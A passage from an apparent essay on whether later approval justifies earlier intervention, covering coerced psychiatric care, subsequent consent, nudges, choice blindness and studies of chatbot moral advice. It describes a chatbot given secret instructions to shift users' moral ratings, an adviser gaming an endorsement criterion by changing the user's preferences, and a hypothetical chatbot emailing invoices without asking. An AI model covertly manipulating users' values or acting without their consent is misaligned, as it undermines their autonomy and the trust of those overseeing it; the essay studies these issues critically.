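The way hospitals treat patients seems to matter too. In the ten-country study, 58% of patients whom staff had medicated by force later approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the rest. Among Gardner's patients who had denied needing hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who didn't. In England, each extra point of satisfaction with care in the first week, on a ten-point scale, went with 27% higher odds of approving a year later. These are associations, and people who were more inclined to accept treatment may have needed less force. Approval also varied between countries. When researchers in 11 European countries asked patients the same question after three months, approval ranged from 46% in one country to 86% in another. National differences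 in law, hospital practice or the kinds of patients detained could all have contributed.

Reviews of patients' own accounts are less favourable than the 63% suggests. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* reviews 20 papers in which some patients described necessary protection and others described a violation of their autonomy. One patient compared being admitted to a mother taking over when "you don't have any more in you". *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, which covers research up to 2025, reports that negative experiences dominate earlier reviews of such accounts. It also cites an analysis of 18 surveys in which 74% of involuntary patients felt coerced.

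### Can later consent justify earlier force?

Even if a survey with no missing answers found that 83% of detained patients later approved, their approval would not obviously make the detention permissible. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, tried to explain how it could. She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own good. Such an act seems to violate the person's right to be left alone, but she argues that the person can waive this right by consenting. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, she allows this consent to come before or after the interference, and she also counts people who never say anything as consenting if they would consent when asked or when told some relevant fact.

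Van De Veer objected that people keep a right until they give it up. It is mysterious how a patient's consent on Friday could affect what her doctor was entitled to do on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that this is no stranger than a bank lending money today because the customer will repay it later. He also considers a patient who is struck by lightning before she can consent. He discusses the view that a doctor's act should be judged by what the doctor could reasonably expect. On that view, the lightning makes no difference, just as a surgeon isn't to blame for relying on a cleverly forged consent form.

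If reasonable expectation is what counts, the survey rates matter because they are the best guide to whether the next patient will consent. An English doctor who relied on the 40% figure would expect most detained patients not to approve a year later. The London figure of 83% covers only patients who regained capacity, and nobody knows at admission who will. Of the 94 patients the London team followed, 29 (31%) both regained capacity within a month and endorsed the decisions, though more may have recovered later. Chwang says the expectation has to be high enough but doesn't say how high.

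Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In an example he takes from Van De Veer, thugs knock a traveller unconscious, so he misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller is glad to have missed it but may still think the thugs wronged him and demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting after the event means no longer minding what someone did and giving up any claim against them, which a person can do without being pleased. By this definition, none of the surveys above measured subsequent consent, because a patient who says she needed to be in hospital may still want to sue the hospital.

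Chwang's hardest case is a man who forces sex on an unwilling partner because he is justifiably confident that she will consent afterwards. Most people will call this rape whatever she says later. Chwang's main answer is that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time typically outweighs consent given at another time. He observes that earlier consent doesn't override a refusal at the moment of sex either. But injecting someone with a drug against their will is also an intimate intrusion, so the same rule might well apply to forced injections.

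These objections don't rule out a more modest use of later approval. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal and may show only that doctors were right not to give the refusal excessive weight. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* adds that approval isn't always necessary. If we pull a man back from a bridge he didn't know was unsafe, and he condemns us for it, we were still justified, but we now know his view and shouldn't do it again.

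### When treatment produces the approval

The most troubling objection is that an intervention can cause the approval that its defenders then cite. Chwang imagines a scientist who brainwashes people into consenting to whatever he has done to them. Chwang says their earlier opinion should count for more than the one the scientist gave them. That doesn't help with children, who may have had no earlier opinion. Their parents restrict them while also teaching them the values they will later use to judge those restrictions. Chwang answers that approval counts only if it came about through the person's own reasoning, but he admits that he leaves the details "nebulous".

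The dispute in psychiatry is mostly about why patients change their minds. A doctor may say that medication restored a patient's judgement, while a critic may say that weeks on the ward taught her to describe herself as staff did. Either process would lead more patients to say that they had needed hospital. Gardner's results are evidence against a simpler explanation, that treatment just makes people agreeable or cheerful, because patients would then also have remembered less coercion and being treated more fairly, and they didn't. But the results leave open the possibility that patients learned to see themselves as ill.

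Counting only patients with capacity, to find the approvals that came from sound reasoning, can be partly circular, because capacity includes appreciating that the information about an illness applies to oneself. Owen (2013) found that among people who understood the information well, appreciation mattered more to judgements of capacity in psychiatric settings, whereas reasoning mattered more in medical ones. A patient who sincerely rejects her diagnosis may therefore be at risk of being excluded from the count because of the same belief that leads her to disapprove of treatment. If the London researchers had wrongly judged ten such objectors to lack capacity, adding them back would lower approval from 83% to 64% (29 of 45). There is no evidence that this happened, and the researchers assessed capacity before asking for patients' views to reduce bias. But anyone who excludes dissatisfied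 people as confused needs a test of confusion that doesn't depend on their dissatisfaction.

### Approval given in advance

Some patients consent, while they are well, to being admitted or treated by force in a future crisis. They do this through a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient draws it up with the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

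Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and professionals for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* because there was little evidence of how the people involved saw the directives' benefits and risks. In Britain, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, to find out why people with the condition might want or reject a directive.

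Forced treatment can't have produced approval that the patient gave beforehand in a directive. This approval is also more specific, since a person can agree to one hospital or drug and refuse another. But the patient is predicting how the crisis will feel, and people often predict their feelings badly. Many people who write these directives will have been through an earlier crisis, though, and know more than someone imagining one for the first time. Their directive is partly a hindsight endorsement of how doctors treated them last time. It is also more convincing than a favourable answer to a researcher, because they are accepting the same treatment again and giving up the chance to refuse it.

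A conflict remains between the person who signed the directive and the person who is now resisting. Chwang reports that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg would give most weight to the person's most voluntary decision, and perhaps to the earlier one if two decisions were equally voluntary. That usually favours the directive, but Chwang doubts that the directive should always prevail. He asks whether a doctor may end the life of a mildly senile patient who wants to live, just because she asked for this while her mind was clear.

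### Better off, as judged by which self?

Governments and companies also try to improve people's choices without force. A *nudge*, such as a reminder, a warning or a default that applies unless people opt out, steers them toward one option while leaving the others open. In their book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden argued that this phrase was ambiguous, and Sunstein tried to clarify it.

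Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) begins with easy cases. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him reminders. He would approve of the reminders before and after getting them. Ted, who has tried to stop smoking, is also glad when gruesome pictures on the packet make him quit.

The criterion may not identify the better advice when people have no settled preference beforehand. Thomas can't decide whether to have a risky operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. He is equally content and judges himself better off either way, so the doctor can't use his approval to choose which advice to give. Sunstein accepts this, and suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what well-informed people choose when nobody has steered them.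 He also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, in which the hero has come to love Big Brother, as a reason not to be entirely comforted by approval that a nudge has created. But he thinks the criterion still rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that even Thomas's contentment may not last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement varies with how someone presents the choice, so it can't determine how they should have presented it. Sugden thinks that Sunstein's argument depends on people having stable "latent" preferences underneath their errors, and that psychology gives no good reason to believe such preferences exist.

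This is a problem for hindsight scores as well, because a follow-up question also frames the choice. The bookkeeper may say yes if the evaluator first reminds her of the money her firm recovered, or no if the evaluator first mentions the friends she lost, and either answer would be her own. Asking at two different times, as with the patients, doesn't solve this unless the evaluator can also say which circumstances let the bookkeeper judge best.

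Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help against their own weaknesses. In Sunstein's survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue. Sugden objects that the question covered even small issues and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather see how many people choose to restrain themselves when they can. At one betting firm he mentions, the 2.7 million online customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1% of customers. Many of the others may have had no gambling problem, though.

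### Advice that can be declined

Sunstein treats coercion as very different from nudging, and Sugden would go further and not call help paternalistic when people ask for it. If Sunstein is right that a satnav is paternalistic, Sugden says, then so is every mechanic and gardener we hire, and the word loses its meaning. Moral advice that someone requests and may ignore is most like this hired help. The adviser hasn't overridden a refusal, so the recipient's later approval only has to show whether the advice was good. It doesn't have to excuse overriding a refusal, as it does under the "thank you" theory.

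The distinction holds only if the recipient is free to say no. If a chatbot with access to the bookkeeper's email sent the invoices to the auditor without asking her, it would have decided for her. She might be glad a year later, like the traveller who missed his plane, and still be right to object. An adviser that keeps pressing a frightened or confused person until she gives in may also leave her little real choice, even without using force.

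Unlike people who decline advice, patients treated against their will can judge what they refused, because they went through it. Among Gardner's involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61% still said afterwards that they hadn't needed it. That gives advisers reason to doubt that people who reject advice would have been grateful in the end if they had followed it, especially as these patients had been ill enough for doctors to detain them.

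## Moral views and memories that change after the advice

A patient who approves of treatment she once refused may be judging it by standards she acquired in hospital. Advice can also change the people who later judge it, even if they were free to ignore it. By the time an evaluator asks the bookkeeper whether she was right to report her friend, her moral views may have changed, perhaps because of the advice. She may also remember her own conduct as better than it was.

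### Defending the opposite view

People often fail to notice when somebody reverses their stated moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the questionnaire, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should.

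Participants missed slightly more than half of these reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had gone on to argue clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The missed reversals changed answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at an end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

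Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. People can give fluent reasons for a view they did not hold a few minutes earlier, so an evaluator learns less from the bookkeeper's reasons about whether she has thought her verdict through.

### How long the shifts last

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick immediately, so their experiment doesn't show whether any change in people's views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They had 140 people rate political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the displayed answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same proposals about a week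 later, both groups had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

Interviewing recipients repeatedly could change their views. If the bookkeeper has to explain every few months why she was right to report her friend, explaining could strengthen her approval. Evaluators could ask for her rating before her reasons, and compare her with recipients they contact only once, at the end.

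Other experiments suggest the effect is less general. Strandberg and colleagues cite one in which false feedback changed people's preferences for faces at first but had no effect a week later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions, and participants were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claims only that this change held "at least momentarily".

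The evidence on memory is also mixed. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who missed a swap later misremembered their answer in the swapped direction 68% of the time, but misreported only 19% of unaltered answers. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, however, most people could still reproduce their original ratings whether or not they had noticed the swap. Until researchers know when the original memory survives, an evaluator who wants to remind the bookkeeper of what she said a year ago should show her the original conversation rather than a chatbot's summary, which might contain errors that she would accept and then defend.

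### Chatbots that take a side

The experimenters in these studies offered no arguments, but a chatbot giving moral advice usually recommends something. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues published an early test of whether people's judgements follow such recommendations. Participants read a prewritten answer about whether to sacrifice one person to save others, and their own judgements moved toward it.

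Few people ever face that choice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of the 189 participants that it came from a philosopher. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. Participants trusted the supposed philosopher more than the chatbot but followed both equally.

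In a second study, of 490 people, participants' opinion of a chatbot adviser was a poor guide to its influence on them. Before giving moral advice, the chatbot answered practice questions, sensibly for half the participants and absurdly for the rest. The absurd version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants thought much less of the absurd chatbot, but when it later gave normal moral advice, their views moved just as far toward that advice. They also moved further after selfish advice (22 points on average) than after unselfish advice (15 points), although participants rated the selfish adviser as less trustworthy. Most participants probably started closer to the unselfish end and so had more room to move the other way.

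### Shifts that last two weeks, and shifts that last minutes

Landes and colleagues measured opinions straight after the advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed people for two weeks. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below.

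Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had urged them to judge leniently fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and to 6.81 at follow-up. Ratings of neutral cases also fell over the two weeks, from 5.58 to 5.38, so about 0.47 points of the fall exceeded ordinary drift. Among the 26 people the chatbot had urged to be stricter about some acts, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.67. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants did not notice the persuasion.

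The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could explain some of the change. The neutral cases don't rule this out, because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses exclude it, but a study in which the chatbot also pushed people toward the extremes would be more convincing.

A chatbot can also affect what people care about without recommending anything, though perhaps only briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the current one. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told each model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend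 a decision or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled people with various values.

Compared with reading the summary, talking to a chatbot moved people's priorities toward personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points. This was mainly because people gave higher ratings to self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power. They did not report caring much less about others. Extra thinking time may explain part of the change, since the conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading. By the end of the third dilemma, which took only about six minutes and which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 and was no longer detectable.

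The two results are compatible. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a particular verdict, and participants later rated the same cases again, perhaps remembering their previous answers. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a new dilemma.

Hindsight scores are better at detecting brief influence on a recipient's values than lasting influence. Suppose a conversation makes the bookkeeper unusually concerned with her own position for ten minutes, and in that time she promises her friend to keep quiet. A year later she judges the promise by her ordinary values and may well regret it, in which case her answer counts against the advice. If the conversation changes her values permanently, she judges the promise by her new values and approves, so her answer counts in the advice's favor.

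### Persuasion by reasons and deference

Advice can permanently change someone's moral views without being bad advice. The bookkeeper may never have considered what the fraud was costing the owners, and an adviser who points this out has improved her judgement. It is more worrying if she adopts the adviser's conclusion just because the adviser stated it. Her approval a year later may then be little more than a repetition of the adviser's opinion, and approval from a hundred recipients who all deferred in this way would add almost no evidence beyond that opinion.

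Landes and colleagues tried to separate the two in a third study, with 663 participants. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option. One group read plausible reasons for it, another read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel unappreciated if they sell for too little, and a third read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the problem. The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points toward the selfish option, and plausible reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. They add that Krügel and colleagues (2026) independently found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's recommendation more persuasive in a sacrificial dilemma.

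However, the reasons for selling a laptop at the higher price are fairly obvious. Someone who reads a bare recommendation to do so may think of those reasons unaided and be persuaded by them. Participants did say that the plausible reasons raised more points they hadn't considered, which counts somewhat against this explanation. An experiment using facts that participants could not have guessed would be a better test.

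Changing the facts of the case may help an evaluator detect deference. Just asking the bookkeeper for her reasons is not enough, because people readily construct reasons for views they never held. If she says she was right to report her friend because the owners could not afford the losses, the evaluator could ask about a wealthy firm that would never have missed the money. Someone whose view depends on that reason should become less sure, whereas someone who only remembers the conclusion will probably give the same answer.

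### Judging events by a person's final preferences

RLHS assumed that a user's preferences stay fixed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume instead that AI systems inevitably change them, and propose limits on how. They represent a person's preferences at time *t* by θ_t, which includes passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. A trajectory τ is a whole course of events up to a final time *T*, including changes in the world and in the person's beliefs and preferences. The AI system should pursue the person's well-being only in ways that satisfy certain constraints, one of which is **reflective endorsement**:

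D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

Here D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with the course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. It is high if she would then prefer that some readily available change had been made. The tolerance ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept.

This is close to a hindsight endorsement, although it covers everything that happened, not just the advice. It also has the same weakness. The formula includes only the final preferences, so an adviser can satisfy it by changing them. The question is whether any of the four other constraints Kanwal and Tran propose would prevent this.

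Suppose the bookkeeper's adviser has taught her to put loyalty first, without saying anything false. She keeps quiet and is content at time *T*.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values. The advice easily meets this constraint and might even reduce conflict, since she no longer feels torn between her friend and the firm. *Epistemic integrity* requires that an AI system not increase the factual errors on which preferences depend. It would rule out encouraging the false beliefs about surveillance that some of Claude's users adopted. But Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it, so it doesn't address a bad moral view that comes with accurate facts. *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what she wants. That would discourage a hasty, irreversible step, but once the adviser has convinced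 her that loyalty comes first, there is less uncertainty about what she wants, so the constraint restricts the adviser less.

*Bounded influence* is the most promising. It compares the preferences a person can be expected to have under the adviser with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limits both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose the weight the bookkeeper gives to loyalty runs from 0 to 1, and she keeps quiet whenever it is above 0.5. Without the advice, it would have stayed at 0.48. An adviser who permanently raises it to 0.52 has reversed her decision with a gap of only 0.04. A limit of 0.05 on any single step would allow the advice, but a limit of 2 on the total would forbid it, because the gaps add up to 2.08 over 52 weekly steps. Many people ask for moral advice because they are close to such a threshold, so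 a small change in their preferences can reverse their decision.

A budget strict enough to stop this push would also stop an equal push from 0.52 to 0.48, which would lead her to report the fraud. The constraint measures how far her preferences move, not whether they improve or whether she responded to reasons or deferred. Because the formula compares expected preferences, an adviser equally likely to push her by the same amount in either direction could show no gap. Kanwal and Tran accept part of this objection. They say that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination, and that someone has to make further moral commitments about which changes are improvements.

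A stricter rule would require a person to approve of the advice under her earlier preferences as well as her later ones. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar proposal by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. This rule would exclude advice that a bookkeeper could approve of only after being converted. But inaction always passes the test, so the rule might often recommend doing nothing. It would also reject advice that taught a selfish person to care about others, if the person would have objected beforehand.

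A more modest safeguard is to write down the bookkeeper's standards before she hears any advice. A year later, the evaluator could ask her to judge what happened both by her present views and by the recorded standards. If the two answers differ, the advice isn't necessarily bad, since she may have learned something. But the evaluator then knows which conversations to read to find out how her views changed.

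### Remembering one's own wrongs

The bookkeeper could keep the same values but apply them to a flattering memory of what happened. In five experiments with 3,190 people, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020, *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*) found that people tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when they had an incentive to remember accurately. This happened mainly to people who had fallen short of their own standard of fairness, and the effect disappeared when they no longer felt responsible for falling short.

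These errors would raise hindsight scores for advice that should score low. If advice leads someone to act against her own standards, her later disapproval should reveal it, but she is especially likely to remember behaving better than she did. For example, a bookkeeper who kept quiet to protect her own job might remember pressing her friend to repay the money when she had only hinted at it.

Advice might also make such errors less likely. Someone who thinks "the chatbot told me to" may feel less responsible for what she did, and so have less reason to remember it as better than it was. She might then remember her behaviour accurately and blame the adviser for it, while a user whose adviser stressed that the choice was hers might remember behaving better than she did and approve of the advice. This is only a possibility, since Carlson and colleagues did not study advice, but it could make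 the more directive adviser score worse for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

People tend to describe a wrong differently depending on whether they committed or suffered it. In *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict* (1990), Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman asked people to write about a time someone had angered them and a time they had angered someone else. As wrongdoers, they tended to describe an isolated incident that had understandable causes and was now over, whereas as victims they tended to describe behaviour that made no sense and had lasting consequences, often as part of a longer series of offences.

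The same people wrote both kinds of account, so personality differences between wrongdoers and victims can't explain the contrast. But each person described two different events, and may have picked a milder one for the story in which they were at fault. The study therefore doesn't show whose accounts were more accurate, and victims may also exaggerate. It does suggest that an evaluator who hears only from the person who acted will tend to hear that any harm was small and is over.

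Records can correct some errors of memory. Emails and bank statements might show what the bookkeeper said to her friend and when the payments stopped, but they can't show how much the harm mattered to the people who suffered it.

### When other people bear the cost

A recipient can remember everything correctly, keep the values she started with and still approve of bad advice because the harm fell on someone else. The person who breaks a promise to sell a laptop for $200, for instance, gains $100 at the uncle's expense.

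Evaluators could ask the uncle too, but the people most affected by advice can be hard to ask. If the bookkeeper keeps quiet about the fraud, asking the owners whether they approve would reveal it. If she reports it anonymously, asking her colleague about the advice would tell him who reported him. Evaluators may have to ask people in similar positions how they would judge such a case, but those answers are predictions again. Some affected people, such as young children, can't answer at all.

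Even with a full set of answers, the evaluator has to combine them. Suppose the bookkeeper, her colleague and the firm's two owners could all judge each course of action from −10 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), knowing all the consequences:

| Who answers | Report the fraud | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | −1 | 3 |
| Colleague | −9 | 6 |
| First owner | 7 | −8 |
| Second owner | 7 | −8 |

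Which advice scores higher depends on the rule for combining these numbers:

| Rule | Report the fraud | Keep quiet | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the bookkeeper | −1 | 3 | Keep quiet |
| Average all four people | 1 | −1.75 | Report |
| Average, with the owners as one party | −1 | 0.33 | Keep quiet |
| Average, leaving out the colleague | 4.33 | −4.33 | Report |
| Use the lowest rating | −9 | −8 | Keep quiet |

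None of these rules is morally neutral. Leaving out the colleague assumes that a thief has no legitimate complaint about getting caught. Averaging all four people gives a firm with ten owners more say than a firm with one, even if the theft is the same size. Using the lowest rating protects whoever objects most, but it rewards people for exaggerating. One person's −8 may also reflect a smaller loss than another's −3. Kanwal and Tran note that research on AI systems serving several people has shown that no single objective can satisfy everyone when their aims conflict. They list ways to combine people's views, including voting-style aggregation and agreed principles, but don't choose among them.

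Some answers deserve more weight because of who gives them. If the colleague says a year later that the bookkeeper was right to report him, his answer is better evidence than the owners' approval, because the report harmed him and benefited them. This extends Sherman's point about judges who stand to profit. Weighting answers this way helps when self-interest may have distorted them, but it doesn't settle a sincere disagreement about whether loyalty to a friend can excuse hiding a theft.

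Evaluators can avoid choosing a rule for combining the answers by publishing each group's separately, such as "85% of recipients and 30% of the other people affected endorsed the advice". Readers can then see that the advice favored recipients over the others. Training a chatbot is harder, because standard methods require a judgment of which of two replies is better. The developers would have to pick the weights before training, and so decide how much the owners' losses count against the bookkeeper's friendship.

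## When being glad of a choice shows that it was right

Publishing each group's answers would show who approves of a piece of advice, but evaluators would still need a reason to think that approval a year later bears on whether the advice was right. One family of theories provides a direct reason, because it makes value depend on what people would approve of under suitable conditions.

### Value as informed approval

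*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, that is, when we imagine as fully and vividly as possible what it would be like. Lewis takes valuing a thing to be wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. Peter Railton proposed a related account of what is good for a particular person. In the version examined in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. Philosophers often call this better-informed self an ideal adviser.

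Hindsight looks like a step toward such conditions. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of desires going wrong without information. A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and has no wish to. Similarly, the bookkeeper could only imagine a silent office before she reported her friend, but a year later she knows what it is like.

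But if approval makes advice right, it is not obvious why evaluators should wait a year for it when they could get it today. David Enoch made a general version of this objection in 2005. We clean a watch and check its battery because we want it to match a time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no point in cleaning it. Enoch argued that using information to improve people's desires also makes sense only if those desires are supposed to match independent facts about value. In that case, those facts, rather than the desires, make the advice right.

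Sobel replies that the information is meant to give people an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. A careful test of which ice cream you like best would have you clear your palate between samples and would vary their order, so that you respond to each ice cream and not to whatever you tasted before it. The testers needn't believe that one flavor is best apart from your liking it. On this reply, the bookkeeper's later approval is better than her immediate approval because by then she is responding to what reporting was like, not to the adviser's description of it.

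Even if Sobel is right, his defence concerns what is good for a person, and keeping quiet could be good for the bookkeeper and still wrong. Railton's account of moral rightness counts the interests of everyone affected equally, so her approval alone can't settle whether keeping quiet was right. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium as Lewis's paper, Michael Smith (1989) holds that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One candidate principle is that we have some reason to relieve someone's pain if we can. The bookkeeper may learn from a year of consequences who is in pain, but if she doesn't accept the principle, this won't bring her any closer to meeting Smith's conditions.

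### A judge who has lived one life

To judge which of two things is better, John Stuart Mill proposed consulting people who have experienced both, and these theories descend from his test. The bookkeeper has experienced only reporting. She still has to imagine keeping quiet, as she did before she reported, because she can't erase the past year and try the other option. She may not be calm either, if a colleague snubbed her that morning, and living with the consequences doesn't make her impartial between herself and the firm's owners.

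Sobel and Connie Rosati have both doubted that there could be a perfect judge for her to approximate. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the ideal-adviser approach unworkable. If the adviser learns about possible lives by living them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. After years in three cities, she can't find out what a remote village is like for someone who has never left it. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she may remember several conflicting verdicts, each of which seemed correct at the time. She would need a further standpoint to choose among them.

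*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises a similar problem about character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means developing some sensibilities or stifling them. To appreciate either life fully, you already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

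Rosati also doubts that such an adviser would have any authority over us. If I lack empathy and my ideal adviser has it, I may not care what she wants for me. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself is obsessed with it.

Norlin replies that Rosati's objections apply only if "full information" means knowing everything about one's options. If it means knowing everything a person is capable of knowing, the adviser doesn't have to be a chameleon. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This reply helps hindsight scoring, because a real bookkeeper could sometimes meet the lower standard. But it gives up the comparison that made an ideal adviser attractive. A bookkeeper who reported a fraud and another who kept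 quiet could both be calm and as well informed as they can be, and still disagree about which course was better.

Shemmer also points out that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably tell me. In the earlier example of the corrupt auditor, the bookkeeper may wish she had distrusted him, but doing so would have been reasonable only with some reliable warning. So even on this kind of theory, her later knowledge doesn't automatically show that she should have wanted something else at the time.

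### The fourteen-year-old mother

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a poor start, although his life is worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. She loves her son and is glad he exists, and Parfit thought it reasonable for her not to regret having conceived him.

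Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers whether the girl could have used this future gladness as a reason to conceive. People often reason this way. Elizabeth Harman herself stayed home to work on a paper instead of seeing a movie because she knew she would be glad the next day. The girl's version, spelled out, is:

1. If I conceive now, I will later prefer to have done so.
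2. That preference will be reasonable, and I won't be in a worse position to judge than I am now.
3. If I can foresee a reasonable preference of that kind, I should already have it.
4. So I should now prefer to conceive.
5. So I should conceive.

Harman doesn't think we can reject step 2 on the grounds that love has clouded the mother's judgement. The mother can recognize that waiting would have meant fewer strains and a better education, and would have been better overall. She can still reasonably prefer the world with her son in it, because she loves him in particular and not whichever child would have had the best start.

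Harman rejects step 3, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It resembles a principle about beliefs. If I know that I will reasonably believe something later, when I am at least as well informed, then I should arguably believe it now, as I would believe an expert. That may be correct for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, and the truth won't have changed. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, which can change. At fourteen the girl has no son to love, so she has nothing to weigh against the reasons for waiting.

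The girl would probably also be glad if she waited and had a child in her twenties. This shows that something is wrong with the reasoning, since it implies that she should both conceive and wait, but it doesn't show what. If the only problem were that she would be glad either way, we could conclude that both choices were reasonable, but Harman thinks that conceiving at fourteen is not.

Choosing whichever option would make someone gladder doesn't solve the problem either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the family considerably worse off. If Mary has the baby, she will be passionately glad because she'll love the child, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, because people rarely feel so strongly about having been prudent. An evaluator who compared how glad she would be in each case would advise her to have the baby.

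Harman applies the same reasoning to abortion. A woman who can foresee that she would love her child can't infer from this alone that she should continue the pregnancy. The mothers in the Turnaway Study who no longer wished they'd had an abortion may have been reasonable, but their gladness doesn't show that the clinics were right to turn them away.

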